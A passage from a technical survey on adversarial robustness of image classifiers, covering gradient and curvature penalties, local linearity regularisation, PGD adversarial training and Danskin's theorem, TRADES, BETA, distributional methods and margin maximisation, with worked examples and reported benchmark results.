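The first-order terms don't cancel when an adversary chooses the direction of the change. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, show that to first order

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + r\,\|\nabla L\|_*$$

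where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, the fastest rate at which the loss can rise per unit of perturbation size. For an l2 adversary this is the l2 norm of the gradient. An l-infinity adversary can change every input value by $r$ in whichever direction raises the loss, so the relevant norm is the sum of the absolute derivatives, called the l1 norm. If each of the 3,072 derivatives for a small image has size 0.01 and the radius is 0.03, the loss rises by 0.92. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically shift the loss by only about 0.017.

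In the linear example with an l2 radius of 0.25, the formula gives 0.127 + 0.119 = 0.246. The exact worst case is 0.313, because the logistic loss rises more steeply as the margin falls. After doubling the weights, the formula gives 0.054, less than half the exact value of 0.127.

In a deep network the error can be much larger. For a margin that is flat only close to the input, as in the earlier example, the formula predicts no damage. But in their experiments, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order term dominated and that gradient penalties also helped against multi-step attacks. They also found that gradient sizes differed strikingly between training and test images. They suggest that outside the training set, networks may revert to gradients like those they had before training, which would limit the effect of any penalty applied only at the training images.

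The formula also connects penalties to adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, for small perturbations, training on equal parts clean and attacked inputs is the same as adding a gradient penalty with weight $r/2$. For FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), which attacks with a single l-infinity step, the matching penalty is the l1 norm of the gradient.

### Computing the penalties

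Drucker and LeCun called their method double backpropagation. One backward pass computes the input gradient, and a second goes back through that whole calculation to find the derivative of the penalty with respect to every weight.

The full Jacobian needs a separate backward pass for each class, which is impractical with a thousand classes. Hoffman and colleagues instead draw a random direction $\hat v$ of length 1, use its components to form a weighted sum of the class scores $z$, and compute the input gradient of that sum. With $C$ classes,

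$$\|J\|_F^2 = C\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_x(\hat v\cdot z)\|^2\big]$$

so a single draw gives an unbiased estimate. Suppose there are two classes and the rows of the Jacobian are perpendicular, with squared lengths 9 and 1. The exact value is 10, and the estimate lies between 2 and 18 depending on the direction.

These errors largely cancel over a batch of inputs. With 100 images per batch, one random direction per image gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual for a LeNet on MNIST and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori had already used the same projection to improve clean accuracy in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), and also found no loss compared with the full calculation.

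On MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues' penalty cut the Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1 and left clean accuracy at about 99%. The network trained with the penalty withstood random noise better than networks trained with weight decay or dropout, two standard ways to prevent overfitting. It also resisted PGD better than an adversarially trained network, but that comparison favours the penalty. The adversarial training used single-step attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.01, while the PGD test allowed changes of up to 32/255, or about 0.13.

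### Why smooth activations help

ReLU networks make gradient penalties hard to optimise. A single unit with output $\max(0, x+b)$ has a slope with respect to its input $x$ of 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. A small change to the offset $b$ almost never switches the unit, so the derivative of the slope with respect to $b$ is zero almost everywhere, as is the derivative of an error count.

In a deep ReLU network, gradient descent can still lower the penalty by shrinking weights, but the derivatives leave out the effect of units switching on and off. A step that should reduce the penalty can therefore increase it by changing which units are on. Smooth activations such as softplus, GELU and SiLU avoid this problem. The slope of softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, rises gradually from 0 to 1, so it responds to small changes in the offset.

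Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured how much this matters on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took a trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GELUs or SiLUs, which reduced its accuracy to zero, then fine-tuned it for three epochs to recover. A third copy kept its ReLUs and got the same fine-tuning. They then trained each version for 50 epochs, once with an l1 gradient penalty and once with adversarial training, and tested it with AutoAttack at an l-infinity radius of 4/255:

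| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean accuracy | Gradient penalty: under AutoAttack | Adversarial training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU added about 23 points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty and only one point with adversarial training. This probably explains much of why earlier gradient penalties performed disappointingly on large data sets. However, all three networks had the same penalty strength, and a weaker penalty might have lowered the ReLU network's clean accuracy less. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that training could collapse even with smooth activations if the learning rate started too high or the optimiser didn't adapt its step sizes.

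### Gradient penalties against adversarial training on ImageNet

Their main experiment used a Swin Transformer, a more accurate image network that already has smooth activations. Starting from a network with ordinary training, they trained it for another 100 epochs on

$$0.8\,L(x) + 1.2\,r\,\|\nabla L(x)\|_1$$

with $r = 4/255$, computing both terms only on natural images. (They also rescale the gradient to account for the way they normalise pixel values.) The ratio of the two weights is 1.5, so this is the first-order estimate of the worst-case loss at a radius of 6/255, larger than the radius used in the test. The extra strength may compensate for the curvature that the estimate leaves out.

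They compared it with adversarial training using three PGD steps per image, following the strongest published recipe for ImageNet at the time:

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

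The gradient penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation. Raising its weight to 1.4 and lowering the weight on the loss to 0.6 increased robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The gap to adversarial training widened at larger radii but stayed below 10 points in tests with 100-step PGD up to 32/255. Further checks, including attacks that don't use gradients, gave no sign that training had merely made the network's gradients useless to an attacker.

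On CIFAR-10, training with the penalty gave 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255, compared with 42.05% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was higher, at 77.74% compared with 69.81%. The adversarial baseline looks weak, since other researchers have reported clean accuracies near 80% for adversarially trained networks of similar size.

The gradient penalty was also more stable than single-step (FGSM) adversarial training, which is supposed to be equivalent for small perturbations. In a long run on the Swin Transformer, FGSM training collapsed, while training with the penalty didn't. By epoch 57, the FGSM-trained network had 52% accuracy against FGSM but under 10% against 100-step PGD.

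Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried controlling only the direction of the gradient. In robust networks the gradients are largest along the edges in an image, while in ordinary networks they are larger in flat regions. Training the gradients of the class scores to line up with image edges, with no explicit penalty on their size, gave 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack. The researchers conclude that this alignment directly causes robustness. But the training may also have made the gradients smaller, and two similar penalties, one using the loss gradient and one using absolute values of the score gradients, failed to produce robust networks.

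### Penalising curvature

Swin Transformers trained with the gradient penalty and with adversarial training had the same average l2 gradient norm (0.31) and nearly the same curvature at the clean images. But when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved each image towards an adversarial example, curvature rose faster in the network trained with the gradient penalty, and its gradient and loss ended up higher. This suggests penalising curvature as well as the gradient.

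Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, had found that adversarial training makes the loss much flatter around each image. To find out whether this flatness causes robustness, they analysed a loss that is a quadratic function of the perturbation. The l2 distance to the nearest error is then at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

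where $g$ is the input gradient, $\nu$ the largest curvature, and $c$ the rise in loss needed to cause an error. With $\|g\| = 1$ and $c = 1$, this distance is close to 1 when the curvature is tiny, 0.5 when it is 4 and 0.33 when it is 12. The bound is exact if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature, which is roughly true of adversarially trained networks. Two inputs with the same loss and gradient can therefore differ threefold in robustness.

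Their method, CURE, penalises the change in the gradient over a short step:

$$\|\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)\|^2$$

where $z$ is the direction of the gradient's signs and $h$ the length of the step. Because the step is finite, the penalty also picks up bends between the linear pieces of a ReLU network, which second derivatives at a single point miss.

After 20 epochs of fine-tuning with CURE, a ResNet-18 had 36.3% accuracy against 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. A larger network reached 41.4% with CURE and 45.8% with adversarial training. Lower curvature thus seems to account for much, but not all, of the benefit of adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from higher-order effects or from imperfect tuning of their method.

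### Penalising departures from linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise the largest error of the first-order approximation anywhere in the perturbation set:

$$\gamma = \max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla L(x)\big|$$

Adding this error turns the first-order estimate into a true upper bound, since for every perturbation in the set

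$$L(x+\delta) \le L(x) + |\delta\cdot\nabla L(x)| + \gamma$$

In the linear example, $\gamma$ is 0.067, and 0.127 + 0.119 + 0.067 equals the worst-case loss of 0.313. The method, local linearity regularisation (LLR), adds both $\gamma$ and the gradient term to the training loss. Qin and colleagues use softplus activations because the method requires a smooth loss.

Finding $\gamma$ requires a search over perturbations, so LLR still needs the inner maximisation used in adversarial training, and a poor search can underestimate the bound. But LLR needs far fewer search steps than adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with one or two PGD steps produced networks with 0% accuracy under a strong attack, because the loss around each image had become so jagged that a short search no longer found the bad perturbations. Penalising $\gamma$ alone, again with two steps, gave 44.5%.

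On ImageNet at a radius of 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained using LLR with 2 search steps reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. LLR training took 7 hours, while adversarial training took 36 on the same hardware. But Qin and colleagues tested only 1,000 images, and LLR's accuracy advantage disappeared at a radius of 16/255. At that radius, its accuracy under attack was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

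The lead over adversarial training may also be due to weaker baselines in 2019. The Swin Transformer in the later ImageNet comparison, adversarially trained with only three PGD steps, reached 56.12% under AutoAttack at the same radius of 4/255. The networks differ too much for a direct comparison, but adversarial training evidently no longer needs 30 steps to do well on ImageNet. The main argument for a plain gradient penalty is therefore that it takes less computation, since its robust accuracy was 4.5 points lower than that of adversarial training.

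### Choosing an architecture

Differentiable measures can also guide the design of a network. *DSRNA* (Hosseini, Yang and Xie, 2020) starts with an oversized network and multiplies the output of each building block by an adjustable number. Gradient descent tunes these numbers for low loss and high robustness on validation images, and the blocks with the largest numbers form the final architecture. *DSRNA* measures robustness either by a certified bound, computed by passing upper and lower limits through every block, or by the norms of the Jacobian's rows. On CIFAR-10, the search took 4 GPU-days with the certified bound and at most 1 with the Jacobian. Both versions produced networks with about 97.5% clean accuracy and nearly 60% accuracy against 100-step PGD, three points better than the best rival search method. These figures call for caution, because the clean accuracy is about ten points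 above that of the adversarially trained networks tested by Qin and colleagues, and *DSRNA* didn't use AutoAttack. On ImageNet, two rival methods did slightly better against PGD. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) later tested the Jacobian measure on all 6,466 distinct architectures in a standard collection. Its ranking of the architectures agreed well with their accuracy under small perturbations but not under larger ones, as expected, since the Jacobian is measured at a single point.

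### Training the right reaction

Some changes to an input should change the output, and a penalty on all sensitivity discourages the network from responding to them. In *Training Image Derivatives*, Avrutskiy (2023) trains a network to locate three corners of a cube from a 41-by-41-pixel image. For any small change to the image, Avrutskiy calculates which cube would most closely match the altered image, then trains the network's derivatives to reproduce the corresponding shift in the corners. The resulting network was twice as robust and five times as accurate as the best network trained to keep its output unchanged. The calculation requires a formula for how the image changes as the cube moves and turns, which ordinary photographs don't have.

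## How is the worst-case loss differentiated?

A gradient penalty only estimates the worst-case loss, while adversarial training searches for it. Most later work on adversarial training starts from the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} L(\theta, x+\delta)\Big]$$

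where $\theta$ stands for the weights and the average runs over the training data. The inner maximisation attacks the network, and the outer minimisation trains it. Gradient descent on the weights therefore needs the derivative of a maximum that only a search can find.

### One training step

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, with pixel values from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues used an l-infinity radius of 8 and seven search steps of size 2. Each search starts by adding a random change of up to 8 to every pixel. It then repeats the PGD update

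$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each derivative, so every pixel moves by 2 in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has left the perturbation set back to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel's original value is 100, its random start is 103 and its derivative stays positive. The pixel moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108, and there it stays.

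After the seventh step, the network processes the perturbed image like any other training image. Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, treating the perturbed pixels as constants, so no derivative passes back through the search. The optimizer then updates the weights once. When the same image comes up again, the search restarts from a new random point.

To check whether such a search comes close to the maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual test images and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, even though the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set. They conjectured from this that other gradient-based attacks wouldn't find much higher losses, but conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist. Their best CIFAR-10 network had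 an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

### Why training can hold the perturbation fixed

Changing the weights affects the worst-case loss in two ways. The loss at the current worst perturbation changes, and the worst perturbation itself moves. The training step ignores the movement, and the linear model shows why this can be correct. An l2 adversary's best perturbation is $\delta^* = -r\,w/\|w\|$, which makes the worst-case margin

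$$w\cdot x + b - r\|w\|$$

The derivative of the worst-case margin with respect to $w$ is $x - r\,w/\|w\|$, which equals $x+\delta^*$. Backpropagation gives the same derivative if we treat the input $x+\delta^*$ as a constant, since the derivative of $w\cdot(x+\delta^*)+b$ is then also $x+\delta^*$. A small change in $w$ rotates the worst perturbation, but this rotation has no first-order effect on the margin because $\delta^*$ already minimizes the margin over the perturbation set.

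Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, extends this to other losses. It requires a closed and bounded perturbation set and a continuous loss. The loss must also have a derivative with respect to the weights that varies continuously with both the weights and the perturbation. If the weights move in direction $d$, the worst-case loss $F$ then changes at the rate

$$D_d F(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in S^*}\ d\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta)$$

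where $S^*$ contains every perturbation that attains the maximum. If there is only one, $F$ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at that one perturbed input.

Real training breaks some of these conditions. ReLU units have kinks, so the weight derivative isn't continuous, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that such networks need a more general version of the theorem. PGD also finds only an approximate maximum. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges this but notes that adversarial training works well in practice.

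A poor approximation of the worst case can stop training altogether. For example, the loss $\theta\delta^2$, with $\delta$ between −1 and 1 and a positive weight $\theta$, is largest at $\delta = \pm 1$, where its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is 1. A gradient-based search that starts at $\delta = 0$ stays there because the slope in $\delta$ is zero. The derivative with respect to $\theta$ is also zero at that point, so $\theta$ is not updated. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* warns of this kind of failure. In this example, a random start almost always avoids it.

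### When several perturbations tie

Mądry and colleagues took Danskin's theorem to mean that the gradient at any worst-case input gives a descent direction, so that a small enough step in that direction lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed with a counterexample that this can be false when several inputs tie for the highest loss.

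Volkan Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, gives a small example in a talk on later work by Robey and colleagues. The loss is $\theta\delta$, with $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$, every perturbation gives a loss of zero. If the search returns $\delta = 1$, the gradient is 1, and a training step might lower $\theta$ to −0.1. The worst perturbation is then $\delta = -1$, and the worst-case loss has risen from 0 to 0.1.

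In that case $\theta = 0$ was already optimal, so no step could have helped. With two weights, the gradient at one worst-case input can point the wrong way even when a good step exists. Suppose perturbations A and B both have a loss of 1, with weight gradients (3, 1) and (−2, 1), and the losses are linear in the weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, the result depends on which gradient we step against:

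| Gradient used | Loss at A | Loss at B | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's gradient, (3, 1) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Plain average, (0.5, 1) | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shortest weighted average, (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A smaller learning rate doesn't fix the step based on A, because the loss at B still rises by five times the rate. Danskin's theorem implies that moving along A's gradient raises the worst-case loss, but not that moving in the opposite direction lowers it.

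Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses the last row of the table. It collects several high-loss perturbations, computes the weight gradient at each, and finds the shortest weighted average of these gradients. Here the weights are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. To first order, stepping against this average lowers every loss in the collection, unless its length is zero, in which case no direction lowers them all. The full set of tied perturbations can be infinite, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) notes, so a finite collection gives only an approximation.

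Exact ties may be rare in deep networks, but near ties cause similar problems. In Cevher's example at $\theta = 0.01$, the worst perturbation is unique and the gradient is correct, yet any step longer than 0.02 overshoots and raises the worst-case loss. In their restart experiments, Mądry and colleagues found many perturbations that were far apart but had nearly equal losses. This supports using PGD as an attack, but it also makes a gradient from a single perturbation least reliable.

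On CIFAR-10, DDi was more stable than PGD training and increased robustness faster early on. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports this early gain in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations using each batch's statistics. With ReLU and batch normalisation, PGD training still did better, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

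Part of the explanation may be that later steps can make up for a bad one. If the loss is convex in the weights, the gradient at any worst-case input is a subgradient (a generalised slope) of the worst-case loss. Subgradient steps can raise the loss temporarily but still converge to the minimum if the step size shrinks suitably. This is only an analogy for deep networks, because their loss isn't convex in the weights. Random starts may also help, because successive searches return different perturbations.

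Training may also fail to converge if the perturbation is held fixed for too long. Suppose $\theta$ in Cevher's example must also lie between −1 and 1, and each player makes its best reply to the other's last move. If $\theta = 1$, the adversary picks $\delta = 1$, the defender replies with $\theta = -1$, the adversary switches to $\delta = -1$, and the cycle never ends. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that such alternation can fail to converge even for a linear classifier in a game whose unique equilibrium is robust. Ordinary adversarial training avoids the extreme version of this problem by taking only one small weight step after each search for a perturbation.

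### TRADES: a separate term for clean accuracy

The min-max objective trains only on perturbed inputs and has no separate term for accuracy on clean ones. Hongyang Zhang, Yaodong Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The robust error is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies under at least one change in the perturbation set. It is the sum of the natural error, which is the share misclassified without any change, and the boundary error, which is the share classified correctly but close enough to the decision boundary for an adversary to push across. In tests by Robey and colleagues, a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training had a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 83.7% on clean inputs and 44.4% under a strong attack, so its natural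 error was 16.3% and its boundary error was at least 39.3%.

Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own differentiable surrogate:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x) + \beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

where $p$ is the list of class probabilities that the network outputs. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean input. The second is the largest KL divergence that a perturbation can cause between the clean and the perturbed output, and it doesn't involve the label. The weight $\beta$ sets the trade. With $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary training, while a very large $\beta$ favours a network that gives every input the same output, since that makes the second term zero. Values of about 5 or 6 are usual.

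In the linear example with an l2 radius of 0.25, the adversary cuts the probability of the correct class from 0.881 to 0.731, a divergence of 0.067. With $\beta = 6$, the TRADES objective is 0.127 + 0.403 = 0.530. Doubling the weights lowers this objective by 14%, to 0.455, but lowers the worst-case loss by 59%. Greater confidence alone reduces the TRADES objective less because the divergence rises slightly, to 0.073.

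The search for the largest divergence can't start at the clean input, where the divergence and its gradient are both zero. TRADES therefore adds a little random noise to the input first.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues derive their objective from an upper bound on the robust error. The practical version replaces part of that bound with the KL divergence. Robey and colleagues argue that the objective then loses calibration, the property that minimising a surrogate loss also minimises the error.

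MART trains on the perturbed input and gives the divergence term more weight when the network assigns the correct class a low probability on the clean input. Logit pairing, also a related method, penalizes the squared difference between the network's raw scores for the clean and perturbed inputs. Later tests showed that it could make networks look more robust than they are by hindering gradient-based attacks.

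### Giving the adversary a different objective

An adversary that maximises cross-entropy can miss an error, as the earlier ten-class example showed. Robey and colleagues also construct a case where this happens with a linear classifier and an exact search.

The perturbation that maximises cross-entropy can leave the prediction correct even when another perturbation within the same radius causes an error. For example, suppose a classifier has three classes with scores $(-x_2, -x_1, x_1)$, and the first class is correct. At the input (0, −1) the scores are 1, 0 and 0. Within an l2 radius of 0.8, cross-entropy is highest for the perturbation (0, 0.8), which changes the scores to 0.2, 0 and 0. The loss is 0.97, but the prediction is still correct. The perturbation (0.57, 0.57) gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, which causes an error even though the loss is only 0.92. Maximising cross-entropy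 here lowers the correct score as far as possible, but an error only requires one wrong score to exceed the correct one.

Their non-zero-sum formulation keeps cross-entropy for the defender and gives the adversary the score difference mentioned earlier:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta^*)\big], \qquad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ \max_{j\ne y}\big(f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\big)$$

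where $y$ is the correct class. If the maximum is negative, no perturbation in the set causes an error, so the adversary's problem is an exact restatement of the search for one.

The algorithm, BETA (best targeted attack), runs a separate search for each wrong class, taking gradient steps that increase the difference between that class's score and the correct class's score. With ten classes, this means nine searches per image. The network then trains on the perturbation with the largest difference. A smoother variant trains on all nine perturbations and gives more weight to those with larger differences, so perturbations with nearly equal differences have a similar influence on the network's parameters.

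In the old formulation, Danskin's theorem lets training ignore how the worst perturbation moves as the weights change, because that perturbation maximises the loss being differentiated. BETA's perturbation maximises a score difference instead, so its movement can affect the cross-entropy to first order, but the algorithm still holds it fixed. With two classes, cross-entropy depends only on the margin, so both objectives pick the same perturbation and the problem does not arise.

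Robey and colleagues compared training methods on a ResNet-18, using CIFAR-10 and an l-infinity radius of 8/255. They tested both the network from the end of training and the best one along the way, as judged on held-out images. The attacks include APGD, a PGD variant from AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size:

| Training | Clean accuracy (best) | 40-step PGD: best | 40-step PGD: last | APGD: best | APGD: last |
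|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 47.76% | 42.92% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 48.41% | 41.55% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

At their best points in training, the four methods with 10 steps are within two points of each other under APGD. They differ more at the end of training. Networks trained with PGD, TRADES and MART suffer from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images peaks soon after the learning rate first drops and then declines. With BETA, it hardly declines. Robey and colleagues attribute this to the corrected objective, but BETA also runs nine searches per image while the others run one, which could also explain the difference.

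The size of the effect is also uncertain. Under 40-step PGD, the PGD-trained network lost more than six points of accuracy by the end of training, but under APGD it lost less than two. APGD should be the stronger attack, yet the final network was more accurate under it than under PGD. Compared with saving the best PGD-trained network during training, BETA adds little robustness and takes considerably longer per epoch.

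BETA was more clearly useful as an attack. On nine leading robust networks, 30 steps of BETA gave accuracies within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's and ran about five times faster. The targeted version of APGD, which also attacks one wrong class at a time, did as well or slightly better on all nine, so the gain seems to come from targeting each class separately rather than from anything particular to BETA.

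### Distributional versions

Another way to deal with ties is to change the inner problem so that it has only one solution. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2018) limits how far the adversary can shift the whole data distribution, whereas adversarial training limits each input separately. The shift is measured with a Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of moving the points of one distribution to form another. If the cost is squared l2 distance and the budget is an average of 0.01 over 100 images, the adversary can move every image by 0.1, or move one image by 1 and leave the rest unchanged.

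Optimising over distributions looks harder than optimising over perturbations, but a duality result turns it back into a separate problem for each input:

$$\max_{Q:\,W(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[L] = \min_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{x'}\big(L(\theta,x')-\gamma\|x'-x\|^2\big)\Big]\Big\}$$

Here $P$ is the data distribution, $Q$ is the shifted distribution and $\rho$ is the budget. The adversary now incurs a penalty of $\gamma$ times the squared distance, which replaces the perturbation set. Sinha and colleagues fix $\gamma$ in advance and train on the penalised inner maximum.

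The penalty curves downwards everywhere, so if $\gamma$ is large enough to outweigh the upward curvature of the loss, the inner problem is concave and has a unique maximiser. Gradient steps find this maximiser quickly, and Danskin's theorem then gives the exact gradient of the worst-case loss. This requires a smooth loss, so the network needs smooth activations instead of ReLU.

In the linear example, the logistic loss has a curvature of at most 4 along $w$ and the penalty contributes $-2\gamma$, so any $\gamma$ above 2 guarantees a single peak. But no $\gamma$ above 2 lets the adversary reach the boundary, which is 0.5 away. With $\gamma = 3$, for example, it moves the input by 0.12. With $\gamma = 1$, it moves the input by about 2, far past the boundary, but the guarantee no longer holds. Sinha and colleagues accordingly claim only moderate robustness for their guarantees.

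In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020), the adversary learns a distribution of perturbations with a high average loss for each input, and the network trains on samples from it. Maximizing the average loss alone would put all the probability on the worst perturbation, which is ordinary adversarial training, so the method also rewards the adversary for keeping the distribution spread out. Danskin's theorem doesn't apply directly because the set of distributions may not be compact (the general form of "closed and bounded"). Under extra assumptions, though, it is still valid to solve the inner problem and then take the weight gradient at its solution.

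### What current methods use

Recent methods keep the inner search and change what the network learns from the perturbed inputs. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) still list PGD training, TRADES and MART as standard benchmarks. They first looked at boundary samples, training images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack with a tenth of the usual radius. Shrinking or removing the perturbations on these images barely changed the robustness of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and a suitable perturbation size improved clean accuracy. Shrinking or removing the perturbations on the other images badly damaged robustness.

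Their method therefore uses smaller perturbations on boundary samples. It also adds a term based on two random alterations of each training image, $\dot x$ and $\ddot x$, such as different crops. An attack perturbs both, giving $\dot x'$ and $\ddot x'$, and the network trains to make its output on a blend of these match the same blend of its outputs on the unattacked versions:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\dot x',\,\ddot x'} \ell\big(f(\lambda\dot x'+(1-\lambda)\ddot x'),\ \lambda f(\dot x)+(1-\lambda)f(\ddot x)\big)\Big]$$

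where $\lambda$ sets the blend and $\ell$ measures the mismatch. As in TRADES, the target is the network's own output and not a fixed label, so the output may change gradually across the perturbation set as long as the predicted class stays the same. Wang and colleagues report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than four standard baselines and 14 recent methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

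## Can the distance to the nearest error be maximised directly?

Adversarial training usually uses the same radius for every image. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) argue that no single radius suits a whole data set, because some images are far more ambiguous than others. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, clean accuracy after PGD training fell from 85.1% with a radius of 8/255 to 68.9% with a radius of 16/255. At 24/255 training failed, and accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

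Training at a fixed radius is also unreliable for images whose nearest error already lies inside that radius. Suppose that, in some direction from an image, the margin reaches zero at a distance of 0.3 and is −1 at the training radius of 0.5. An update could lower the loss at 0.5 by raising the margin there to −0.5, yet move the zero crossing from 0.3 to 0.2. Ding and colleagues prove, using the negative margin as the loss, that lowering the worst-case loss raises a lower bound on the distance to the nearest error if the radius is smaller than that distance. If the radius is larger, lowering the loss raises only an upper bound, and the distance may shrink.

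Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how often adversarial training moves the decision boundary closer to a training image. In one step of adversarial training on a ResNet-18, the boundary moved closer to about 29% of the correctly classified training images with an error within 8/255, even though the step had used those images. Conflict between images in the same batch probably explains some of this, and no choice of radius would remove that conflict.

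The alternative is to increase each image's distance to its nearest error directly, without setting a radius. This requires differentiating a distance that can only be found by search.

### The gradient of the distance

Let $\hat x$ be the boundary point nearest to an input $x$, so that the margin $m(\hat x, \theta)$ is zero. Now change the weights slightly, so that the margin at $\hat x$ rises by a small amount. The boundary has to move outwards until the margin is zero again. Since the margin falls at a rate of $\|\nabla_x m\|_*$ per unit of distance, the boundary moves by the rise divided by that rate. The gradient of the distance $d$ is therefore

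$$\nabla_\theta\, d(x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, m(\hat x,\theta)}{\|\nabla_x\, m(\hat x,\theta)\|_*}$$

The nearest point may also move along the boundary, but this doesn't change the distance to first order, because $\hat x$ already minimises it. Danskin's theorem lets adversarial training hold its perturbation fixed for a similar reason.

In the linear example, raising the offset by 0.4 raises the margin at the old boundary point from 0 to 0.4, so the formula predicts that the distance will grow by 0.4/4 = 0.1. It does, from 0.5 to 2.4/4 = 0.6. Simply doubling a model's weights can improve the worst-case loss but not the distance.

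The formula uses the slope at the boundary, not at the input. In the earlier example, where the margin is flat around the input and then drops with a slope of 40, the formula correctly predicts that raising the offset by 0.4 moves the boundary out by 0.01.

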